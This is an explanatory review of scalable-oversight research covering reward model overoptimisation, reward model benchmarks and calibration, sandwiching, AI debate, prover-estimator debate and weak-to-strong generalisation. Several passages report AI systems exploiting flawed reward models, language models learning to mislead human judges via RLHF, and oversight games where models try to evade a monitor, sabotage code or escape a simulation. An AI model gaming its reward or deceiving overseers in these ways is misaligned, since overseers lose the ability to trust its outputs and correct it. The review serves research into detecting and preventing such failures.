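R is the average gold score, with the starting policy's score set to zero. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimised one. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so taking the best of 100 answers gives d ≈ 1.9. The constant α reflects how much optimisation raises the gold score, and β reflects how strongly further optimisation erodes that gain. Both depend on the optimisation method, the proxy's size and the amount of data used to train it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance.

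The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods like DPO, which train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. That paper used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the true judge's.

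Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score a policy reached at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn, however, that this result may depend on their settings.

They suggest that two effects produce the curves. If a proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, choosing answers with high proxy scores partly selects for high noise. When the gold scores and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, the gold score rises on average by only half as much as the proxy score. But this effect alone would slow the rise in the gold score, never reverse it. They attribute the fall mainly to answers that differ from those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may reward length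 even after extra length has stopped helping.

Using a gold model makes premise 1, that the answer key is correct, true by definition. The experiment therefore measures how far a proxy departs from the model that trained it, but not how far that model departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier case of a robot hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A policy that fooled the gold model in this way would have counted as a success. The proxies and the gold model may also share mistakes, since they all use the GPT-3 architecture, and the experiment can't detect shared mistakes, so the real loss could be larger than the measured one. The policies were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and the team warns that the curves may not hold for policies that can.

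Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the gain in true reward achievable from M preference comparisons grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where K is the limit on KL divergence. Their proof assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others, so an informed policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. The expected maximum of n normal draws grows only as √(log n) when n is large.

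This proof does not allow for real reward models' ability to generalise from one answer to a similar one. But the formula also fitted experiments in which a gold model with 70 billion parameters ranked up to 300,000 pairs of answers, accounting for 97 to 99 percent of the variation. The formula implies that going from 500 comparisons to 250,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40 percent, and that a developer who increases K faster than log M risks overoptimisation.

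### What a benchmark score predicts

Most developers choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a difficult benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, and checked how well it predicts results in use. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of them previously unreleased questions from people using chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25 percent. A separate category has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether every correct answer outscores every wrong one.

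The team established the correct answers in different ways. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate. Programs checked whether answers followed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". For mathematics, the team took a majority vote among answers and then checked each example by hand.

Malik and colleagues tested best-of-n by having one language model write 16 answers to each question in seven existing evaluations, then selecting the answer that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers. This is strong evidence that accuracy carries over to new prompts when the selection is mild and the model that writes the answers stays the same.

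The benchmark predicted results in reinforcement learning less well. The team used 17 reward models to train the policy Tulu 3 8B SFT, which started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. Low benchmark scores predicted poor results to some extent. But suitable reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as one trained with DPO, which scored 60.3.

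Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores hardly improved the policy. Their lineage was different from the policy's, since they started from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tulu model. Both lineages descend from the same Llama base model, yet the mismatch mattered more than the benchmark score. Results were also worse when a reward model's training prompts differed from those used to train the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own policy's lineage, instead of downloading the model with the best score.

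### Accuracy and the speed of learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a mathematical reason why accuracy is not enough for reinforcement learning. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but a policy learns from how far apart they are, because training makes answers that score above the policy's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If all the answers a policy is likely to write get nearly the same score, the policy has little to learn from.

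They measure this by reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers drawn from the policy. Two equally likely answers with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a variance of 0.16. With scores of 0.51 and 0.49, the ranking is the same but the variance is 0.0001. Multiplying every score by a constant doesn't really help, and the team puts all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. The problem is that a reward model can rank every answer correctly while spreading its scores mainly over answers the policy rarely writes.

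Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by 10. They also prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve the policy arbitrarily slowly while an almost completely inaccurate one improves it quickly. The inaccurate model in the proof gives a very high score to one good answer.

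They tested the idea on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, again with a large reward model as the true judge. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by compressing the true judge's scores without changing their order. The sixth was 100 percent accurate, but it improved the policy much more slowly than the others, whose accuracy on the policy's own answers was between 59 and 66 percent. Across the six, the increase in true reward after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The negative correlation is due in large part to the sixth model, which the team built to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy best predicted the increase, with a correlation of 0.94.

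These results are about training speed, and a developer whose accurate reward model makes training slow could train for longer. Accuracy still matters for how far training can go, since performance plateaued earlier and sometimes declined with the less accurate reward models. Accuracy is also enough for best-of-n, where a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best answer available, even if it scores that answer only slightly above the others. This difference between training and best-of-n fits what Malik and colleagues found.

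Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for training one policy may be a poor one for another. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with four public reward models and several policies. Accuracy also depends on where the test answers come from. A reward model they trained only on an existing dataset correctly ranked 76 percent of that dataset's answer pairs but only 59 percent of pairs written by the policy. Another, trained only on the policy's answers, ranked 63 percent of the dataset's pairs and 66 percent of the policy's pairs correctly. The first model would have scored higher on a benchmark made from the dataset, although it was less accurate on the policy's answers, which are the ones it would have to score.

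### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Two reward models can also agree with the answer key equally often for different reasons. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that write an explanation before choosing between two answers. They compared Qwen3-14B, a general language model, with RRM-32B, a model trained to judge. The two had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks, including a pairwise version of RewardBench 2.

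The team then used each judge to train a copy of the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on independent tests of reasoning, coding and conversation, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

Lai and colleagues trace the difference to what they call spurious correctness, where a judge picks the right answer but gives an unsound reason. In their example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly, and the judge compares a sympathetic reply with a cold, clinical one. It correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because that reply has bullet points. A policy trained with such a judge can earn the same reward by adding bullet points to a cold reply.

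| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B | Unsound reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 (pairs) | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts that came with an unsound reason. The team also calculated how often each judge got both the verdict and the reason right. Across the judges they used for training, this stricter score correlated with the quality of the resulting policy at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

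The gap between those correlations may make accuracy seem less important than it is. The judges' accuracies on HelpSteer3 were all between about 73 and 76 percent, and a correlation is usually low when one of the quantities hardly varies. The study also used few judges, and the team had trained some of them to give sound reasons.

The stricter score also requires reference explanations to compare with each judge's reasons. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of these after seeing which answer was correct, and it also decided whether each judge's explanation matched. The team checked its decisions against human annotators. Gemini had the lowest rate of unsound reasons when tested as a judge, which may reflect real ability but could also be because its explanations were mostly compared with ones it had written. A judge's written explanation may not be what produced its verdict, although the results suggest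 that the explanation is informative.

Training a judge only on verdicts can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1 to 75.5 percent, but the share of its correct verdicts with unsound reasons also rose, from 40.0 to 46.9 percent. Rewarding the judge only when both verdict and reason were right raised accuracy to 76.3 percent and cut that share to 29.2 percent. Policies trained with this judge averaged 61.7 on the independent tests, compared with 59.4 for policies trained with the verdict-only judge and 53.9 before any training.

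### Calibration on a changing policy

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reported a reward model whose scores stayed close to the truth while a policy trained on them, so reward models do not always deteriorate in use. The reward model reads a mathematics problem and an answer, and gives a probability that the answer is correct. Such a model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the answers are correct, so that about 80 percent of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. Calibration is a stronger requirement than ranking answers properly, and it makes each score meaningful without comparison to other scores.

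The researchers adjusted the judge's probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers written by four other language models, then used the judge without further changes to train Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps, with 256 answers per step. The judge did not have the correct answers, but the researchers did, so they could check all 25,600 of its scores. The average gap between its probabilities and the actual share of correct answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the same underlying language model but read its probabilities in the usual way. The better judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below Qwen3-1.7B's true accuracy throughout training, so there was no sign that Qwen3-1.7B was learning to exploit the judge's errors.

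The policy's accuracy on a separate set of 500 problems rose from 72.2 to 76.8 percent, almost the same as the 76.9 percent it reached when the answer key supplied the reward. With random rewards it reached only 72.8 percent, so not just any reinforcement learning would have helped as much.

The judge's calibration held when the answers came from a different author, but less well when the problems changed. Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained the policy only on 1,758 problems that it usually failed. The judge gave answers to these problems an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17 percent were. The policy still improved, to 74.1 percent, compared with 75.3 percent when trained with the answer key, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate test on programming tasks, only 74 percent of the answers that scored above 0.9 were correct. The judge could read the programs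 but could not run them to find the cases where they failed.

The experiment covers one short training run for each reward, on one small policy. The judge was about 15 times the size of the policy. The difficult case for alignment is a policy that is more capable than its judge and may write wrong answers that the judge can't recognise.

### Checking the answers with the highest scores

If selection finds mistakes at the top of the ranking, a developer can look for them there before deciding how hard to select. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, turn this into a test for best-of-n. They write the expected quality of the selected answer as

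V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

where u is an answer's position in the ranking by score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and Q(u) is the average true quality of answers at that position. The factor n · u^(n−1) shows how much weight best-of-n gives to each position. With n = 64, nearly half the weight falls on the top 1 percent. If Q rises all the way to the top, increasing n never hurts. Increasing n can do harm only if Q turns down somewhere, and a downturn very near the top has no visible effect until n is large.

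Their test subtracts the average quality of all answers from the average quality of the highest-scoring ones. A negative result means that the answers the reward model scores highest are worse, on average, than answers picked at random. They applied the test to 13 reward models on five kinds of task, comparing the top four of 32 answers per prompt with all 32. The result was negative in only 6 of the 65 combinations, all of them in programming. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best with n = 2, and by n = 32 its selected programs were correct 5.9 percentage points less often. A much larger one, Nemotron-340B, made results worse at every n above 1.

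To see whether the test predicts failure, Gui and colleagues split the data in half. They calculated the test result and chose a limit on n using one half, then checked whether the limit helped on the other. Limits clearly helped in 9 of 130 trials, and the test identified these with an AUROC of 0.983. A reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy did almost as well, at 0.972, and the difference could be due to chance. In the six negative combinations, limiting n raised the share of correct selections by about 9 percentage points.

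This is good news for ordinary accuracy, at least for best-of-n with up to 32 answers. But according to the paper, a test on pools of 32 doesn't show anything about larger pools. If one answer in 1,000 is bad but scores highest, it will turn up in only about 3 percent of pools of 32, too rarely to change the average much. In pools of 1,000, the top-scoring answer would be bad about 63 percent of the time.

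### Where the correct answers come from

These checks require very different amounts of labelling. Reward variance depends only on the scores, so measuring it requires no correct answers. Developers can label a benchmark once and then use it to test any number of reward models, which is partly why they rely on benchmarks even though a single ranking cannot suit every policy. The test of the highest-scoring answers requires a labelled pool for each combination of task, policy and reward model. Agnihotri and Kapoor needed 1,024 correct answers to calibrate their judge and many more to show that it stayed calibrated. In mathematics a program can compare each final answer with an answer key, so labelling takes little effort. In areas without a key, someone would have to judge fresh samples of the policy's answers during training.

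Fresh judgements can repair a reward model as well as reveal its errors. Developers often pause training, collect comparisons of the policy's latest answers and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing a fixed total distance d into k such rounds raises the final gold score by β · d · log k, assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. The new comparisons help only if people can tell which of the latest answers is better. If they can't, the new reward model will learn their mistakes, and further training will favour answers that exploit them.

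## Debate and assisted judging tested on questions with an answer key

When people can't tell which of two answers is better, researchers look for ways to help them judge, such as letting them question an AI system about its answer or having two systems argue over it. To test whether the help works, researchers need questions that the judges can't answer alone but somebody else can.

### Sandwiching

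Sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model and experts then grade the outcome, works only for tasks that experts can already check. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra asks what happens once a model surpasses every expert. She starts by assuming that techniques that worked in sandwiching experiments have a good chance of "just continuing to work".

Cotra sees no particular reason for the tools to fail when a model goes from slightly less capable than the best humans to slightly more capable, as long as the experts' knowledge has not found its way into the tools and similar tools have worked in several subjects and for people at several levels of ability. This argument is reasonable for a small step but much weaker for a model far beyond any human. She is also very unsure whether such work would help with a model that behaves well only during training.

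Bowman and colleagues ran the first demonstration. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter model while they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, and QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. They had only five minutes to consult each story. The researchers checked participants' answers against the published ones instead of asking experts to judge them.

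| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either the model or people alone. But the results come from only four participants per task, after the team dropped one from each group who had outperformed the model when working alone. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which would be unavailable in real use. When the group's vote on an exam question was at maximum confidence, it was right only 81 percent of the time.

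The gain on exam questions may not have come from catching the model's mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. They suggest that people partly relied on answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model said. Someone who knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions would score about 55 by guessing the rest. If a model is right on 60 percent of all the questions, and equally often on the 60 the person doesn't know, accepting its answers to those would raise the person's score to 76. That is 16 points above the model's own score, even though the person hasn't found any of its errors.

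That advantage shrinks as models learn more, because people can answer fewer questions that the model can't. The reanalysis doesn't prove that questioning the model was useless, since people may have talked to it longest about the questions they found hardest. Recchia and colleagues also say that the strategy does not explain the gain on the story questions.

More recent sandwiching experiments use harder tasks, but some replace the human participants with language models. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that asks a non-expert simple questions about the website they want, then writes a detailed specification. With GPT-5, the specifications met 67 percent of the requirements in a target document, compared with 50 percent after an ordinary conversation. In the main tests, one language model played the user and could see the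 target document, and another graded the results. The experiment therefore tests whether users can convey what they want, which is part of oversight, but not whether they would notice a false answer.

Some questions span so many fields that no single expert could grade the answers. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to estimate accuracy when each specialist can judge only one option, as when a cardiologist can say that a patient's illness is not heart disease. If there are K options, and a randomly chosen specialist rules one of them out, then

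accuracy = (K − 1) · q − (K − 2)

where q is how often the model avoids the option the specialist ruled out. With four options and a q of 95 percent, accuracy is 85 percent. The 15 percent of answers that are wrong land on the ruled-out option a third of the time, which accounts for the missing 5 percent. This extends known-answer testing to questions that experts can settle only between them. It doesn't reach questions on which the specialists would be wrong about their own options.

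### Debate over a hidden story

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. In its usual form it works like this:

1. A judge receives a question with two possible answers.
2. Two equally capable AI systems each argue for one answer.
3. Each system reads the other's argument and attacks its weak points, over one or more rounds.
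4. The judge decides which answer is right, or gives a probability for each.
5. If the debate is part of training, each system's reward depends on how far it convinced the judge.

The judge has to follow the dispute but doesn't need to know the answer. The proposal rests on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully. If so, a system that lies will usually lose to an opponent that exposes the lie, and training will favour honesty.

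In the first tests with people on hard reading questions, debate didn't help. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges who had not read the full story one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the team added a round of counter-arguments, and judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

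A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a positive result with a longer and more interactive format. Most of the debaters belonged to New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a science fiction story from QuALITY, while the judge could see only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but lost a few points for each extra round.

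The baseline was "consultancy", in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies, a difference that would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time. The debates revealed 3.5 percent of the story on average, so judges did not succeed by reading most of it.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no detectable advantage over consultancy, with judges 78 percent accurate in debate and 80 percent in consultancy. One reason is that GPT-4 was worse at misleading judges. They were wrong 13 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 40 percent when human consultants did. Michael and colleagues infer that as experts become more skilled, debate gets better and consultancy gets worse. But their experiment compared only two levels of skill, and the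 difference between 84 percent accuracy with human debaters and 78 percent with GPT-4 could be due to chance.

Akbir Khan and colleagues supported this inference in 2024 with a wider range of AI debaters. As Recchia and colleagues recount, stronger consultants led judges to less accurate answers, while more persuasive debaters led them to more accurate ones.

The judges in the story experiments had no prior opinion about the answer, which is unlikely in many real disputes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people who already had beliefs about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy on factual claims from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while with consultancy it fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Debate can therefore help people who start with a view, at least on claims that the available evidence settles.

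### A gap in information and a gap in ability

Hiding a story from the judge gives the debaters more information than the judge has. The judge could answer the question after reading the story, and a debater can supply part of what's missing by quoting the right sentence. But the systems that worry alignment researchers would be more capable than their judges. Those judges might have all the relevant facts and still be unable to work out what follows from them, so a quotation couldn't settle the dispute.

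In Khan and colleagues' work, debate had less of an advantage over consultancy when the judge could see the passage, which suggests that debate had helped partly by finding evidence rather than by helping the judge check reasoning. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker language models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding and logic, and found smaller gains from debate than in the experiments that hid the story from the judge. They also tried "open" consultancy, in which the AI picks the answer it will defend. Adding an opponent did not consistently improve overall accuracy, although it did help judges when the AI had picked the wrong answer.

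Open consultancy is hard to beat because current models usually pick the right answer, so a judge can score well by believing them. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is therefore the wrong thing to measure. They propose the agent score difference:

ASD = log p_true − log p_false

Here p_true is the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the AI argues for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives to the false answer when the AI argues for that instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is 0.29, so the AI does better by being honest. A judge who believes everything may be over 90 percent accurate with a truthful model, but both probabilities are then 1 and the difference is zero, so an AI trained by that judge would gain nothing by being honest.

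The team tested the measure on 100 school arithmetic problems, with a calculator that some of the AI debaters could use and the judge could not. Debate gave honesty the largest advantage. Consultancy did worse than rewarding the AI for agreeing with what the judge already believed. The calculator creates only a small gap in ability. The team warns that a method may do well in such experiments only in areas where the correct answers are available.

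*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is the most direct test of an ability gap. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model, which could see the whole problem and the proposed solution, judged whether the solution was right. In the debate condition, a critic (the same strong model in a second role) said whether it agreed with the solution and argued for its position. In the baseline, the only argument the judge saw was the solver's defense of its own work. Judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

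| Solver and critic | Judge | Problems the solver can solve alone | Problems the judge can solve alone | Gain from adding a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +7.3 to +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

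The last two gains could easily be due to chance. The range for Qwen3.5-122B comes from two versions of the judge's instructions, and the team considers the lower figure more reliable. Where the critic helped, it did so mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions, which training would otherwise have rewarded.

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split between successful and unsuccessful pairings to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the correct verdicts reviewed, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking 67 to 82 percent of the time when it judged alone, but 16 to 31 percent of the time with a critic. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so results from these five pairings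 don't establish which condition matters more. They also don't rule out that more capable models simply benefit more from criticism.

These results refute the simplest version of the objection that debate helps only by revealing hidden text, because they show that a critic can help a weaker judge who already has all the information. But the evidence supports criticism more than debate as Irving and colleagues imagined it, since the critic's opening statement produced the whole gain and further rounds changed almost nothing. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that, according to the original theory, extra rounds should matter only for harder problems than those in current experiments.

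Elasky and colleagues advise developers to check, before relying on debate, whether the critic beats the judge on the kind of problem they care about. This is good advice where a program can check the solutions. Where nobody knows the answers, a developer can see that the critic and judge disagree but can't measure which is right more often. The developer would have to measure the critic's advantage on checkable problems and assume it also holds on problems with unknown answers.

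### Arguments too large to check

Debate could also fail because of an obfuscated argument, which is too large for anyone to check in full and has a flaw that neither side can find. Suppose a dishonest debater makes a 1,000-step argument with one wrong step. The honest debater is sure that the conclusion is false but can't find the wrong step, and a judge who checks ten steps at random will find it only 1 percent of the time. The honest debater can say that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument, so the judge learns little from the claim.

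In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in reply. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover can dispute those probabilities, and the debate then moves to smaller claims until it reaches one the judge can check. In the example, an estimator that can't tell the steps apart might give each a 99.9 percent chance of being right. If errors in different steps are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are right is about 37 percent, so the estimator has cast doubt on the argument without locating the mistake.

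The example also shows why the method needs an assumption about stability. If the estimate for each step had been 99.99 percent, the whole argument would have had a 90 percent chance of being sound. The outcome depends on a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point per step, and no estimator is likely to be that precise. The proof therefore assumes that the honest side has an argument whose conclusion doesn't change with small errors in the probabilities. Under that assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. It remains uncertain how many of the questions people will want to ask about advanced AI have such arguments.

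Existing experiments reveal little about obfuscation because their tasks are too easy to settle. A critic can prove a program faulty with one input that makes it fail, and a debater can refute a claim about a story with one quotation. A better test would use long arguments containing an error that the experimenters planted and the debaters can't find. Dishonest debaters would also need to be trained to win, since a model that is only told to argue for the wrong answer may not discover that obfuscation works.

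### Judges who grow more confident

The judge can also be the weak point. Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, so that few participants would know the answers. The AI was right on 75 percent of the questions, and the researchers told participants that it was right most of the time but not always.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, then discussed them with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, but they would have done better by accepting the model's original answer every time. Half of the participants read an argument for each option before the discussion. The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but they did raise it on the questions the model had got wrong. The team had not planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result,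 but Kenton and colleagues had found the same pattern with AI judges.

In the second experiment, 106 people read GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Some also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73 percent of the time and those without it 74 percent. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73 percent.

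Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. The team suggests this was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. A participant who found support for one of GPT-4's claims may have taken it as support for the conclusion, even if the mistake was elsewhere. Without the right answers, the researchers would have seen only that confidence rose after 20 minutes of checking, which would have looked like a sign that oversight was working.

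These experiments tested simple kinds of help from old models, so they don't show that full debate would fail in the same way. But they show that an oversight method should have to outperform simply accepting the model's answer, and that judges in a test should know or suspect what that answer is. A person checking whether an advanced system is safe will probably expect it to say that it is, and may work for an employer who hopes that it is safe.

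Training can make the problem worse, because a model rewarded for human approval can improve its score by becoming more convincing. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing to the people judging them, which they found by comparing the judgments with an answer key. Gao and colleagues measured the same divergence between a proxy score and a gold score, but here the proxy is human judges. Without an answer key, a developer would have seen only that approval had gone up. A method of assisted judging that works on a model's present answers therefore needs testing again after the model has trained against it.

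### Fitting a curve to the gap

Most of these experiments compare a few judges with a few debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, instead measure how the chance of successful oversight changes with the abilities of both sides. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch the other player, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Many models play each role against one another, and the results give each model two Elo ratings per game, on the scale that chess players use. The Guard's chance of winning is

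p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_H and E_G are the ratings of the Houdini and the Guard in that game. With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini is 200 points ahead, the Guard wins 24 percent of the time, and if it is 400 ahead, 9 percent.

The team then plots these ratings against each model's general ability, which they take from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They expect a curve with three parts. Models too weak to play the game all get about the same low rating. Above some threshold, ratings rise in a straight line with general ability, and they level off once models play as well as anyone can.

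The researchers tested the three-part curve on a version of Nim. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by reaching 1, 6, 11 and 16 on the way. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings followed the curve, with some deviations among the weaker models. The ratings levelled off where models had found the winning strategy. Nim is a good test case for the curve because its best strategy is known, so the researchers can explain why improvement stops.

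In Engels and colleagues' debate game, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Engels and colleagues call this promising because it suggests that a good judge might cope with very persuasive debaters. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, but on a fourth, performance mostly stayed flat as judges or debaters became more capable. Each set had only 20 questions.

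The team used the fitted lines to estimate the chance of overseeing a model 400 points above the first trusted Guard. Oversight can happen in several steps, with each model that passes becoming the Guard for a slightly stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the team multiplied the probabilities and chose the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance. The estimate is 51.7 percent for debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 percent for the other three games, which involve finding a hidden killer, detecting sabotaged code and preventing a simulated escape. Debate's estimate is the highest, but it is barely above what a judge would get by tossing a coin, whereas a Guard that acted at random in the other games would almost always lose.

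Unlike a single test at one gap, a fitted curve shows whether oversight gets worse quickly or slowly, and which side gains more from extra ability. Researchers could also test its predictions, for instance by fitting it to weaker models and checking whether it predicts the results of stronger ones.

The extrapolation still depends on the line continuing. The models' general ratings spanned 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, so the 400-point gap is wider than any the team could test. The three-part curve implies that the straight stretch eventually ends, but points on that stretch don't show where, and the calculation assumes that no model reaches the upper plateau. The Houdinis were also following instructions to deceive, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might be better or worse at it.

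Recchia and colleagues raise another doubt about the debate curve. The questions stayed equally difficult as the judges improved, so better judges may have done better because they already knew more of the answers, not because they evaluated arguments better. If so, the curve would be weak evidence of how debate performs on questions too hard for the judge. To find out, researchers would have to make the questions harder as the judges improve, which they can do only while someone can still supply the answers.

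## Training with weak or easy labels, tested against the correct ones

Debate and assisted judging try to improve people's judgements. Another approach is to train a capable model on imperfect judgements and hope that it does better than its supervisors. The training labels may contain mistakes, or they may cover only questions that people find easy. Researchers then score the model against correct labels that they kept out of training.

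### A small model supervises a large one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small language model stand in for people and a larger one for an AI system more capable than its supervisors. For each task, the team at OpenAI did the following:

1. Fine-tune the small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. These weak labels include its mistakes.
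2. Fine-tune the large model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it can do with good supervision. Its score is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the ceiling is 80 percent and the student reaches 75 percent, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor. A PGR of 1 means the student does as well as if it had learned from correct labels, though in this example it would still get a fifth of the answers wrong.

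The students almost always beat their supervisors, but the margin varied widely by task. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. On chess puzzles, the PGR was above 0.4 when the two models were close in size and near zero with the smallest supervisors. On predicting which of several chatbot answers people preferred, the PGR was usually about 0.1. Developers use this last task to train reward models, so the method did worst on the task where alignment would rely on it most directly.

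A student can outperform its supervisor because it has already learned a great deal in pretraining. The weak labels may be enough to indicate which task it should do, even if some are wrong. But training also rewards the student for reproducing their mistakes, and with unlimited data it would eventually match the supervisor's answers exactly. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the first pass through the training data was complete.

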